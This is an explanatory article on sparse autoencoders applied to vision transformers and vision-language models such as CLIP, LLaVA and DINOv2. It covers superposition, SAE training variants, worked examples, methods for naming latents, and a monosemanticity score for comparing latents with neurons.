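# Sparse autoencoders on CLIP, vision transformers and vision-language models

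## CLIP, LLaVA, mixed neurons and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Because a single unit of the larger network often responds to several unrelated things, interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, hope that each direction will represent one recognisable concept, such as parrots or the colour yellow. Most of the early work was on language models, but since 2024 a growing number of groups have trained SAEs on networks that process images. These include encoders such as CLIP, which turn a picture into a vector, and assistants such as LLaVA, which answer questions about a picture in words.

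Vision-language models such as CLIP and LLaVA receive a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" through different input pathways, and they have to connect the two somewhere. The connection might be in single neurons, in directions that an SAE can find, or in neither.

### Patches, the CLS token and the residual stream

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a transformer, the network design behind language models, can classify images split into a sequence of square patches. Their vision transformer (ViT) flattens the pixels of each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce one vector per patch, called a patch token. An image of H × W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² patch tokens. Work on LLaVA most often uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder at a resolution of 336 pixels. Its patches are 14 pixels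 wide, so an image yields 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens, each with 1,024 coordinates.

The model adds a learned position vector to each token because the sequence would not otherwise show where each patch came from. It also puts an extra vector, the CLS (class) token, at the front of the sequence. This token does not correspond to any patch, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image.

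Each layer then updates all the tokens in two steps. Attention moves information between positions, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector already there:

$$z' = \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'$$

where LN is a normalisation step. Because every step adds to a running total, researchers call the sequence of totals the residual stream. An SAE for a vision transformer usually takes one vector from this stream, at one chosen layer. The choice of token matters: a CLS vector describes the picture as a whole, while a patch vector describes mainly one region, mixed with whatever attention has brought in from elsewhere.

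### How CLIP and SigLIP match images with texts

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They had first tried training a network to predict each caption word for word, but this was slow. Training the encoders only to match captions with images was much more efficient.

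Each encoder ends in a linear projection to a joint embedding space, where images and texts are vectors of the same size. For a batch of N pairs, let $x_i$ be the vector of image i and $y_j$ that of text j, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product is then the cosine similarity. CLIP computes all N × N similarities, multiplies them by a learned factor t and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

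The left-hand term trains the model to pick the right text for each image from the whole batch, and the right-hand term trains it to pick the right image for each text. Each batch held 32,768 pairs. After training, the model can classify images into categories without labeled examples of them. To do this, one embeds the name of each category as text and picks the name whose embedding is closest to the image's.

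CLIP's loss depends only on how much higher matching image-caption pairs score than mismatched ones, so an image and its caption don't have to be embedded at the same point.

SigLIP is a close relative of CLIP. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the choice among a batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for every image-text combination. With $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $l_{ij}$ equal to 1 for true pairs and −1 for all others, the loss is

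$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log \sigma\big(l_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big)$$

The learned bias b starts at −10 because almost all combinations in a batch are mismatches, and the model would otherwise have to correct for that early in training. The sigmoid loss did better than CLIP's loss in batches below about 16,000 pairs, and the difference shrank in larger ones. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that SigLIP, like CLIP, still places images and texts in separate regions of the joint space, which is known as the modality gap.

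### How LLaVA passes an image to a language model

CLIP can compare a picture with a sentence but cannot generate text. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the assistant LLaVA by joining CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model. LLaVA discards CLIP's single summary vector and uses the grid of patch vectors. A learned matrix W converts each patch vector to the size of the language model's word vectors. The language model then receives the converted vectors as image tokens, in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question.

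Liu and colleagues first trained W alone on 595,000 captioned images. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, which GPT-4 had written from captions and object positions without seeing the pictures. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout. LLaVA-1.5, the version used in much of the later work, raised the image resolution to 336 pixels and replaced W with a two-layer MLP, as *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes. Its MLP takes vectors from CLIP's next-to-last layer and maps their 1,024 coordinates to 4,096, according to *OnceSelect* (2026).

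The language model therefore receives an image as 576 vectors, or image tokens, that correspond to no words. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested which of these tokens hold the information about an object. They took images that LLaVA-1.5 had described correctly and overwrote the tokens covering one object, plus their immediate neighbours, with an average vector. This changed about 33 tokens per image, and the model stopped naming the object in 72% of cases. Overwriting a similar number of random tokens had less effect. So the image tokens keep much of the picture's spatial layout, and it makes sense to ask what a single token represents.

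### Why neurons mix concepts

A neuron is one coordinate of a model's activations. It is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a CLIP neuron that fires for objects ranging from cellphones to rulers.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the most influential explanation. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. If features have directions $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ and are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$, the activation vector is roughly $x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + x_3w_3 + \dots$. These directions need not line up with neurons. Some features seem to have a more complicated geometry than a single line, so the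 hypothesis is at best a good approximation.

The superposition hypothesis is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Each active feature then looks like a slight activation of many others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. In one of their experiments, a tiny network was given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far such results apply to real networks.

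*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why sparsity is needed by representing three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue point to the corners of an equilateral triangle at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). A dark red of strength ⅓ lands on the point (⅓, 0), but so does a pale salmon made of full red, ⅔ green and ⅔ blue, so the point alone isn't enough to tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours are present at once, each point corresponds to only one mix.

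Neurons can be mixed for reasons other than superposition. Elhage and colleagues say a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture, such as a nonlinearity applied to each coordinate, encourages features to align with neurons. By their account, a transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis, so we would expect its coordinates to be mixed even if it had enough dimensions to represent every feature separately. Many vision SAEs take the residual stream as input, so "cleaner than the neurons" can be an easy standard for them to meet.

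### The multimodal neurons of 2021

Before SAEs, the best evidence for shared concepts came from single neurons. In 2005, neuroscientists described cells in the human brain that each responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of one person, such as Halle Berry. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported the same pattern in CLIP. Neuron 244 in the next-to-last layer of one model responds to photographs of spiders and Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and pictures of the word "spider". Other neurons respond to emotions, regions of the world, brands and seasons. The group sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with recognisable parts, and 6% not yet interpretable.

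The group studied only the image side of CLIP, where written names were pixels in a picture. The neurons are "multimodal" in the sense that they respond both to pictures of a thing and to images of its written name. This leaves open whether the text encoder uses the same coordinates for the same concept. (Responding to written names also makes the model vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a written label makes it misclassify the object shown.) The model was also a ResNet, a convolutional network whose neurons do have a privileged basis, so the 76% is weak evidence about the residual stream of a vision transformer.

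The great majority of people whom CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own; combinations of neurons represent them. In its 2021 article on multimodal neurons, OpenAI reported that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that CLIP represented this information "either as a direction or as some other more complex manifold" (a curved surface).

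*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later described single neurons of this kind in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. When an image encoder supplies the input, these neurons activate on particular image content and push the output towards related words. One of them detects horses. Some concepts therefore have multimodal neurons, but San Francisco and most individual people have to be looked for as directions, and an SAE can find candidate directions without the concepts being named in advance.

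### What an SAE computes

Let h be an activation vector with d coordinates. The SAE has an encoder, a nonlinearity σ and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of z are the latents. Each latent has an activation, which measures how strongly it is present in this input, and a decoder direction, the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat h$. The set of all decoder directions is the dictionary. There are usually more latents than coordinates, and the ratio of the two is the expansion factor. For example, 8,192 latents on a 1,024-dimensional vector give an expansion factor of 8. Some papers also call latents "neurons", which can cause confusion with the neurons of the original model.

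In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The left-hand part is the reconstruction error. The L1 norm on the right is the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Nobody tells the SAE what the concepts are. Labels come afterwards, usually from a look at the images that activate a latent most. The common variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

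- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and charges every active latent in proportion to its activation.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, with no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest latents across a batch of n inputs, so a crowded image can use more of them than a plain one.
- JumpReLU lets a latent through at full strength if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and penalises the number of active latents.
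- Matryoshka SAEs order the latents and require the first few, then larger and larger groups, to reconstruct the input on their own; they combine with any of the variants above.

The L1 penalty pulls every activation towards zero, even those that are already correct. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason for preferring TopK. They also found that up to 90% of latents could end up dead (never activating) unless training includes countermeasures. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. After training, they switch to a single fixed threshold so that an input's latents don't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

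### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose a model has two neurons and represents "phone" as the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "ruler" as (0.6, −0.8). A phone of strength 2 gives the activations (1.6, 1.2). A ruler of strength 3 gives (1.8, −2.4), and an image with both gives the sum, (3.4, −1.2). Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to both objects. If its activation is 2.4, the image may contain a phone of strength 3 or a ruler of strength 4.

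Now take an SAE with two latents, whose encoder and decoder both use the two concept directions, with all biases at zero. On the image with both objects the latents are

phone: 0.8 × 3.4 + 0.6 × (−1.2) = 2

ruler: 0.6 × 3.4 − 0.8 × (−1.2) = 3

The two feature activations are 2 and 0 for the phone alone, and 0 and 3 for the ruler alone. The decoder returns 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 3 × (0.6, −0.8) = (3.4, −1.2), the original vector.

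Training favours these concept directions over the neurons' own axes because they incur a smaller L1 penalty. A dictionary of the axes (with an extra latent for negative values of neuron 2) reconstructs the three images equally well, but its activations add up to 2.8, 4.2 and 4.6, a total of 11.6, against 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 for the concept directions. The advantage comes entirely from the images that show one object, since the axes have the smaller sum on the mixed image (4.6 against 5). If phones and rulers always appeared together, the L1 penalty would not favour separating them.

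The variants behave differently even here. With λ = 0.4 and these directions held fixed, the L1 penalty shrinks the phone's activation from 2 to 1.8. TopK with k = 1 reconstructs both single-object images exactly but drops the phone from the mixed one. BatchTopK with k = 1, given a batch of the mixed image and a blank wall, keeps two activations across the batch, both from the mixed image.

This example has as many neurons as concepts, so it involves no superposition, unlike the example with three colours. There, an encoder built from the colour directions gives pure red the values 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. Red and green together give ½, ½ and 0, so the encoder identifies the right colours but at half strength. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that an encoder of this form, with a suitable bias, can identify which of n features are active in d neurons.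 If the features are either fully on or off, occur independently and have well-spread directions, it succeeds with high probability as long as the expected number of active features is at most on the order of d/log n.

### R-squared and L0

Two numbers describe almost every SAE. R² measures reconstruction over a set of activation vectors with mean $\bar h$:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum\|h-\hat h\|_2^2}{\sum\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}$$

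R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. On the three images with phones and rulers, the two-latent SAE has an R² of 1 and an L0 of 4/3. TopK with k = 1 lowers L0 to 1, but the missing phone adds a squared error of 4 against a total variation of 8.67, so R² falls to 0.54.

R² and L0 don't measure whether a latent is meaningful. An SAE with a third latent can assign one latent to phones alone, one to rulers alone and one to phones with rulers. That dictionary has an R² of 1 and an L0 of 1, better than the dictionary with one latent per concept, and its total activation is also lower. Yet it has no latent that fires whenever a phone is present. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering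 the space with directions, but we would learn nothing about the structure of that space.

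## Training a dictionary on an image encoder, and what it finds

Anyone who trains an SAE on an image encoder has to choose which vectors to use, which images to take them from, how many latents to allow and how many may be active at once. These choices affect R², L0 and the features the SAE finds.

### Final embedding, CLS token or patches

The simplest input for an SAE is the final image embedding, the one vector that CLIP compares with texts. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on the embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. The embeddings had 1,280 coordinates and the SAE had 163,840 latents, an expansion factor of 128. It explained 88% of the variance. Some latents responded to golden retrievers, some to times of day or emotions, and one to images containing two of something. But many of the most active latents responded to image borders,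 compression artifacts and small differences in light.

In the same year, Fry also extracted features from CLIP's image encoder, and Rao and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to label such features in *Discover-then-Name*. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) mention both in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*.

A final embedding describes the picture as a whole, so its latents can't show where anything is. Lim and colleagues addressed this with PatchSAE, which takes the patch tokens inside the transformer as input. The same SAE runs on every patch, so each latent has one activation per position in the grid, and these values can be laid over the picture as a heat map. A latent for dogs should be active on patches that show a dog and zero on the sofa next to it. PatchSAE also collects each latent's activations by class and over the whole dataset (Ro, Choi and Kim,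 *Beyond Semantics*, 2026), which helps separate latents that are specific to one category from latents that fire on almost everything.

Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs throughout a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers and cuts each image into 49 patches. Each SAE had 49,152 latents for 768 coordinates. Patch tokens usually activated 300 to 700 latents, with the highest counts near the centre of the picture. The CLS token activated few latents in the early layers and many more from around layers 6 and 7. This is what we would expect if the CLS token starts out with little information about the image and gathers most of it halfway through the encoder. It also suggests that an SAE trained on the CLS token of an early layer would find few features.

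### How sparse, how many latents, which images

Joseph and colleagues also compared their L0 values with those of SAEs for the language model GPT-2, which average 20 to 50 active latents per token. They took the gap as a sign that vision and language models process information in fundamentally different ways. I.e., an image patch would contain more features at once than a word does. But L0 also depends on λ, the weight of the L1 penalty, and their own measurements show how strongly. The SAEs in this table all reconstruct the output of the same MLP, in layer 5 (counting from 0):

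| λ | Latents active per token | Latents active on the CLS token | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 368 | 31 | 77% |
| 0.00008 | 507 | 40 | 81% |
| 0.00005 | 930 | 93 | 88% |
| 0.00001 | 1,841 | 1,285 | 98% |

The SAE in the bottom row has an excellent figure in the last column, but it uses 1,841 active latents to describe a vector of 768 numbers, which hardly simplifies it. A fair comparison with GPT-2 would hold reconstruction quality fixed. The difference between patches and the CLS token is more convincing because both figures come from the same SAE. However, patches made up 49 of every 50 tokens in an image, and the SAE mostly learned to reconstruct those.

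The same problem affects the 88% that Daujotas reported. One commenter on the post pointed out that variance explained is only meaningful for a given L0, and another asked what the L0 was. With 64 active latents per token, the TopK SAEs of Joseph and colleagues explained between 68% and 83% of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer. The part that an SAE fails to reconstruct can contain useful information. When Daujotas fed reconstructed embeddings to an image generator, the pictures lost some of their aesthetic quality, so he added the missing part back whenever he edited a latent.

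In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew and colleagues try to avoid committing to a single level of sparsity by training a Matryoshka SAE. Its strongest latents must give a usable rough reconstruction of an embedding on their own, and the weaker ones add detail. The loss only rewards good reconstruction at each level, so the order of the latents need not match a human hierarchy of concepts. For a photograph of a terrier, a latent for the texture of the coat could come before one for "dog".

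A dictionary can be too large or too small. About 105,000 of Daujotas's 163,840 latents were dead, and he suspected that 1.4 million embeddings were too few to train them all. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) used only 960 latents for a model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the deep layers, their latents tended to fire across many classes. With a dataset of ten broad categories, the deep latents were more selective. The researchers attribute this to the dictionary's size, since 960 latents are too few for each of 1,000 classes to have its own.

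Most of these groups trained their SAEs on ImageNet, while CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of internet images. An SAE cannot learn a latent for something its training images never show, even if CLIP represents it well. Daujotas planned to add internet images for this reason, hoping for more features of style and beauty. Joseph and colleagues instead trained some of their SAEs on narrower sets, such as celebrity portraits or bird pictures, to fill the dictionary with features relevant to one task.

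### What CLIP represents that DINOv2 does not

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained the same kind of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2 to compare what the two encoders had learned. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on images without captions. The SAEs had 24,576 latents and were trained on patch tokens from layer 11 of 12. To find the latents for something in a picture, a user highlights the patches that show it. The program sums each latent's activation over those patches, then displays the ImageNet pictures that most activate the latents with the highest totals.

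One CLIP latent responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A latent for the United States responded to a portrait of George Washington but not to one of Louis XIV. A third responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The group then searched DINOv2's dictionary for counterparts. The best candidate for Brazil fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. The best candidate for crashes did not fire on some of the examples, and its top images did not show crashes.

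Stevens and colleagues conclude that captions explain the difference between CLIP and DINOv2. Captions can use the word "crash" for both a news photograph and a cartoon, which encourages CLIP to represent them similarly. DINOv2 is trained without captions, and its latents separate the examples by visual details such as crumpled metal.

Language supervision could plausibly explain why CLIP has latents for meanings and DINOv2 has latents for appearances. The examples fit this explanation, but there are only a handful, and the researchers picked them by hand. They also chose the sparsity penalty and learning rate by looking at which features came out. The search went from CLIP to DINOv2, so it could reveal concepts that DINOv2 lacks but not concepts that CLIP lacks. Even then, a missing latent doesn't prove that the encoder lacks the concept. DINOv2 might represent Brazil with a combination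 of latents, or along a direction that a differently trained SAE would have found. The two models also learned from different collections of images, so captions are not the only difference between them.

### Local and whole-image features

A latent labelled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to fur. Ro and colleagues use the term "information scope" for how much of the image a latent's activation depends on. A heat map of the activations isn't enough to determine this scope. Large vision transformers have a few outlier patch tokens, which have unusually long vectors and mostly appear in uninformative areas such as plain backgrounds. Earlier research found that these tokens lose much of the detail of their own patch and instead carry information about the whole image. A latent can therefore be active on a patch of sky without representing anything about the sky.

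To detect such latents, Ro and colleagues cut two crops from the same image, one shifted by a single patch diagonally. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, each crop has 14 × 14 patches, of which 13 × 13 are identical in both, pixel for pixel. Only their position in the grid and a strip of surroundings differ. A latent that responds to local content should stay on the same patches. The group measures how far it moves with the earth mover's distance (EMD), the average distance that activation has to travel to turn one heat map into the other. For latent j, with normalised heat maps $M_1$ and $M_2$ for the two crops, the Contextual Dependency Score is

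$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

where the sum runs over the five images that activate the latent most and D is the diagonal of the shared grid. Here D is 13√2, or about 18.4. If a latent is active on one patch only and jumps six patches to the side, that image contributes 6/18.4, or about 0.33, to the average.

Outlier tokens were indeed unstable. The CLS token's attention to them moved by an average of 5.4 patches between the two crops, compared with 2.5 patches for ordinary tokens. Most latents had low scores, but the distribution also had separate peaks at high scores. Ro and colleagues then removed each group of latents and retrained simple classifiers on what was left. They found that low-scoring latents mainly carry fine spatial detail, while high-scoring ones carry the structure of the scene.

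The score measures instability, though, and scope only indirectly. A latent for snowy scenes that was equally active on every patch would have two identical heat maps, so it would score 0 and count as local. High scores probably identify latents that depend on outlier tokens whose positions change, which is only one way for a feature to be global.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, approach the problem by training a separate SAE for each scale. The global one has 2,048 latents and takes CLIP's final image embedding. The local one has 8,192 and takes patch tokens from the next-to-last layer. A matrix B then predicts the global latents from the local ones:

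$$z_{\text{global}} \approx \text{ReLU}(B\,\bar z_{\text{local}} + b)$$

where $\bar z_{\text{local}}$ pools each local latent's activations over the picture. The entry $B_{ij}$ is the contribution of local latent j to global latent i. Training keeps the entries from going negative and pushes most of them to zero, so that each global latent ends up with a short list of parts. "Street", for example, might have crosswalks, cars and pedestrians. Benou and Riklin Raviv train the two SAEs first, then fit B with both frozen, and finally alternate between adjusting the local SAE and adjusting B. Training everything at once would have made each component chase the others.

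They tested B on Part-ImageNet, where annotators marked the parts of objects in 11 broad categories, such as the wings and feet of birds. For each category and part, they picked the latent that correlated with it best, then checked whether B connected the right pairs. With BatchTopK SAEs, 90% of B's connections were correct, and it found 89% of those that should exist. A simpler method, which connects latents that are often active together, reached 83% and 63%. With TopK SAEs, the advantage was much smaller. B found 65% of the true connections and the simpler method found 58%, with almost equal precision.

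The local latents contain enough information to recover many part-whole relations. But B does not trace how CLIP computes its final embedding. Because B is trained to predict, it would connect wings to birds even if CLIP recognised birds by their beaks alone.

### How latents get their names

The usual way to name a latent is to write down what its top images have in common. Daujotas had Gemini, Google's language model, write the labels from the top images and a standard picture that an image generator had redrawn with the latent turned far up. A human reviewer rated 63% of a sample of 200 labels as good or great. Gemini caused some of the failures. For example, it gave the label "Harmful stereotypes" to a latent that, according to one reader, seemed to respond to casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses.

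Naming latents from their top images doesn't assume that images and text share directions, so it works for DINOv2 as well as for CLIP. But the top images show only the strongest activations in the collection used. Similarly, DINOv2's supposed Brazil latent would have been misnamed if it had been judged by the Brazilian pictures alone.

*Discover-then-Name* uses CLIP's joint embedding space to name the latents of an SAE trained on final image embeddings. Each latent has a decoder direction in that space. The method compares this direction with the text embeddings of a long list of words and takes the closest word as the name. This is fast and needs no human or language model, but it assumes that the direction for a concept in images points roughly towards the text embedding of the word for it.

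At first sight, the modality gap between images and texts seems to rule this out. But if the gap is mostly a constant offset, it does little harm here. Let d be the latent's direction, $y_j$ the embedding of word j and $\bar y$ the average over all words. Then

$$d\cdot y_j = d\cdot\bar y + d\cdot(y_j-\bar y)$$

and the left-hand part of the sum is the same for every word, so it cannot change which word comes out on top. What the method needs is that the differences between words match the differences between images. A bigger practical problem is that some word always comes out on top, even when none of them fits. Joseph and colleagues met a related case when they turned up one latent and watched which of about 5,000 words CLIP then favoured. The top ten included "sand", "desert", "beach" and "floor", with no clear winner, and they suspected that the right word was missing from the list.

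Another option is to compare activations instead of directions. CLIP-Dissect, an earlier tool for naming neurons, records how strongly a unit responds to each of many images and finds the label whose CLIP similarity to those images follows the same pattern. The unit can come from any encoder, so its direction doesn't have to lie in the joint space. The method only requires CLIP to match images with labels correctly. But Benou and Riklin Raviv point out that a latent for license plates may get the name "car" this way, since nearly every image with a license plate also shows a car. They therefore match labels with individual patches, using a model that gives each location an embedding that can be compared with text.

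### Replacing the dictionary with a list of words

One can also skip the naming step by choosing the names in advance. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use a fixed dictionary of text embeddings for 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases, taken from the captions of a large internet dataset. There is no SAE to train. For each image, a standard solver looks for a few words whose embeddings add up to the image's embedding:

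$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-x\|_2^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The columns of C are the word vectors, x is the image vector, and w holds the weight of each word. Weights cannot be negative, because it's unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean. In most experiments, an image ended up with 5 to 20 words.

This depends much more on the joint space than naming does, since sums of word vectors have to reproduce the image vector itself. Bhalla and colleagues list conditions under which it would work: images and texts must contain few concepts each, CLIP must represent those concepts and nothing else, the embedding must be linear in the concepts, and an image and a text with the same concepts must have the same embedding. The modality gap violates the last condition. To correct for it, they subtract the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average word embedding from every word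 embedding, then rescale the results to length 1. Without this step, the method did worse on every measure they tried.

They tested linearity by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and checking whether the combined image's embedding was a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. The best weights for ImageNet pictures were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the true embedding. That fit is only moderately good, because it leaves about 42% of the vector's squared length unexplained. Some of the similarity may also arise simply because all CLIP image embeddings point in somewhat similar directions. For pairs of captions, the cosine similarity was higher, at 0.88.

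SpLiCE's results are similarly mixed. Classifying images from its word weights was nearly as accurate as using the original embeddings, but the reconstructions were poor, often no closer to the originals than those from a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic information in CLIP's embeddings, such as lighting or camera angle, which they don't aim to explain. But the missing part may also contain visual concepts that have no short name. On ImageNet, which includes many animal species with names like "red-breasted merganser", accuracy rose significantly when they added the class names to the word list.

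The word weights can still be informative. SpLiCE represents curly-coated retrievers as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". It gives monarch butterflies a high weight on "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch pictures checked contain purple flowers. A learned dictionary might have a single latent for the retriever, or for the butterfly together with the flowers, which someone would then have to interpret. SpLiCE avoids that step, but it cannot find a concept that is not on its word list.

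### How features form during training

These studies all look at finished encoders, but in August 2026 Järve and colleagues followed features through training. They trained a vision transformer with 12 layers and 192 coordinates per token to classify ImageNet pictures for 300 epochs (passes through the data), saving copies along the way. They then trained SAEs on the CLS token at each layer of each saved copy. The model was small and learned from category labels, not captions, so its features may develop differently from CLIP's.

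To decide whether a latent from one layer and epoch also exists at another, they compare how it and a candidate match rank the same images by activation. They apply the original SAE to the other layer's activations, which misses the feature if its direction has changed. They also search the other layer's own SAE for the latent with the most similar ranking, which misses the feature if that SAE did not learn it. They keep the higher of the two similarities. A feature counts as migrating if the average position at which it is detectable shifts by more than one layer.

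Features moved mostly towards earlier layers, and mostly early in training. At most about 4% of the latents at any layer and epoch moved towards deeper layers. Where movement towards earlier layers was strongest, features shifted by an average of about 2.5 layers. The deep layers also stabilized sooner and more completely than the shallow ones. Järve and colleagues suggest that many features start in later layers and then become detectable in earlier ones. One possible reason is that the training signal reaches the last layers most directly, but the experiment doesn't test this.

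Latents specific to a single ImageNet class also became more common. They made up 70 of the 825 classified latents (8%) after the first epoch and 461 of 1,406 (33%) by epoch 300. Class specificity had no noticeable connection with whether a latent migrated.

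## Measuring whether latents are cleaner than neurons

Looking at the images that most activate a latent can show that it is clean, but a dictionary has thousands of latents, and hand-picked examples are weak evidence about the rest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues proposed a score that can be computed for every latent and every neuron. It measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other.

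### The MonoSemanticity score

The calculation starts with N images that were not in the SAE's training data. A separate encoder, usually DINOv2, turns each image n into a vector $h_n$ of length 1. The similarity of images n and m is $s_{nm} = h_n \cdot h_m$.

Next, one records the activation $a_n$ of the unit on every image and rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

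$$\tilde a_n = \frac{a_n-\min a}{\max a-\min a}$$

Each pair of images gets the weight $\tilde a_n \tilde a_m$, which is large only if both images activate the unit strongly. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) is the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

A score near 1 means that the unit responds to images with nearly identical DINOv2 embeddings. The weights make it unnecessary to choose how many top images to look at. This is useful because a latent for one breed of dog has fewer good examples than a latent for dogs in general.

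For example, a set of four images contains two of parrots, one of a phone and one of a ruler. The parrot images have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of zero. A unit with activations (1, 0.8, 0, 0) puts all its weight on the parrot pair and scores 0.80. A second unit also responds to the phone, with activations (1, 0.8, 0.9, 0). Its weights are 0.8 for the parrot pair, 0.9 for the first parrot with the phone, and 0.72 for the second parrot with the phone, so its score is 0.8 × 0.8 / 2.42, or 0.26.

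An earlier preprint of the paper gives a different formula, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With six pairs, both units would then score 0.107, even though one is clean and the other mixed. The published results can't have come from this formula, because Pach and colleagues report scores above 0.9. If a latent is active on 1% of the images, only about 0.01% of the pairs have any weight, and its score could not exceed 0.0001. Their conference paper divides by the sum of the weights, and *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same version to them.

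### Scores for latents and neurons in CLIP

Pach and colleagues trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder at a resolution of 336 pixels. The inputs were CLS tokens from four layers and the final image embedding, all computed on ImageNet images. K was 20, so an image activated about 20 latents on average. The dictionaries had between 1 and 64 times as many latents as there were neurons. The group then scored all units on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

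The best neuron scored 0.01 in every layer. These are the scores of SAEs with the same number of units:

| Layer | Best latent, BatchTopK | Best latent, Matryoshka | Average, BatchTopK | Average, Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 17 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 22 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 23 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Final embedding | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

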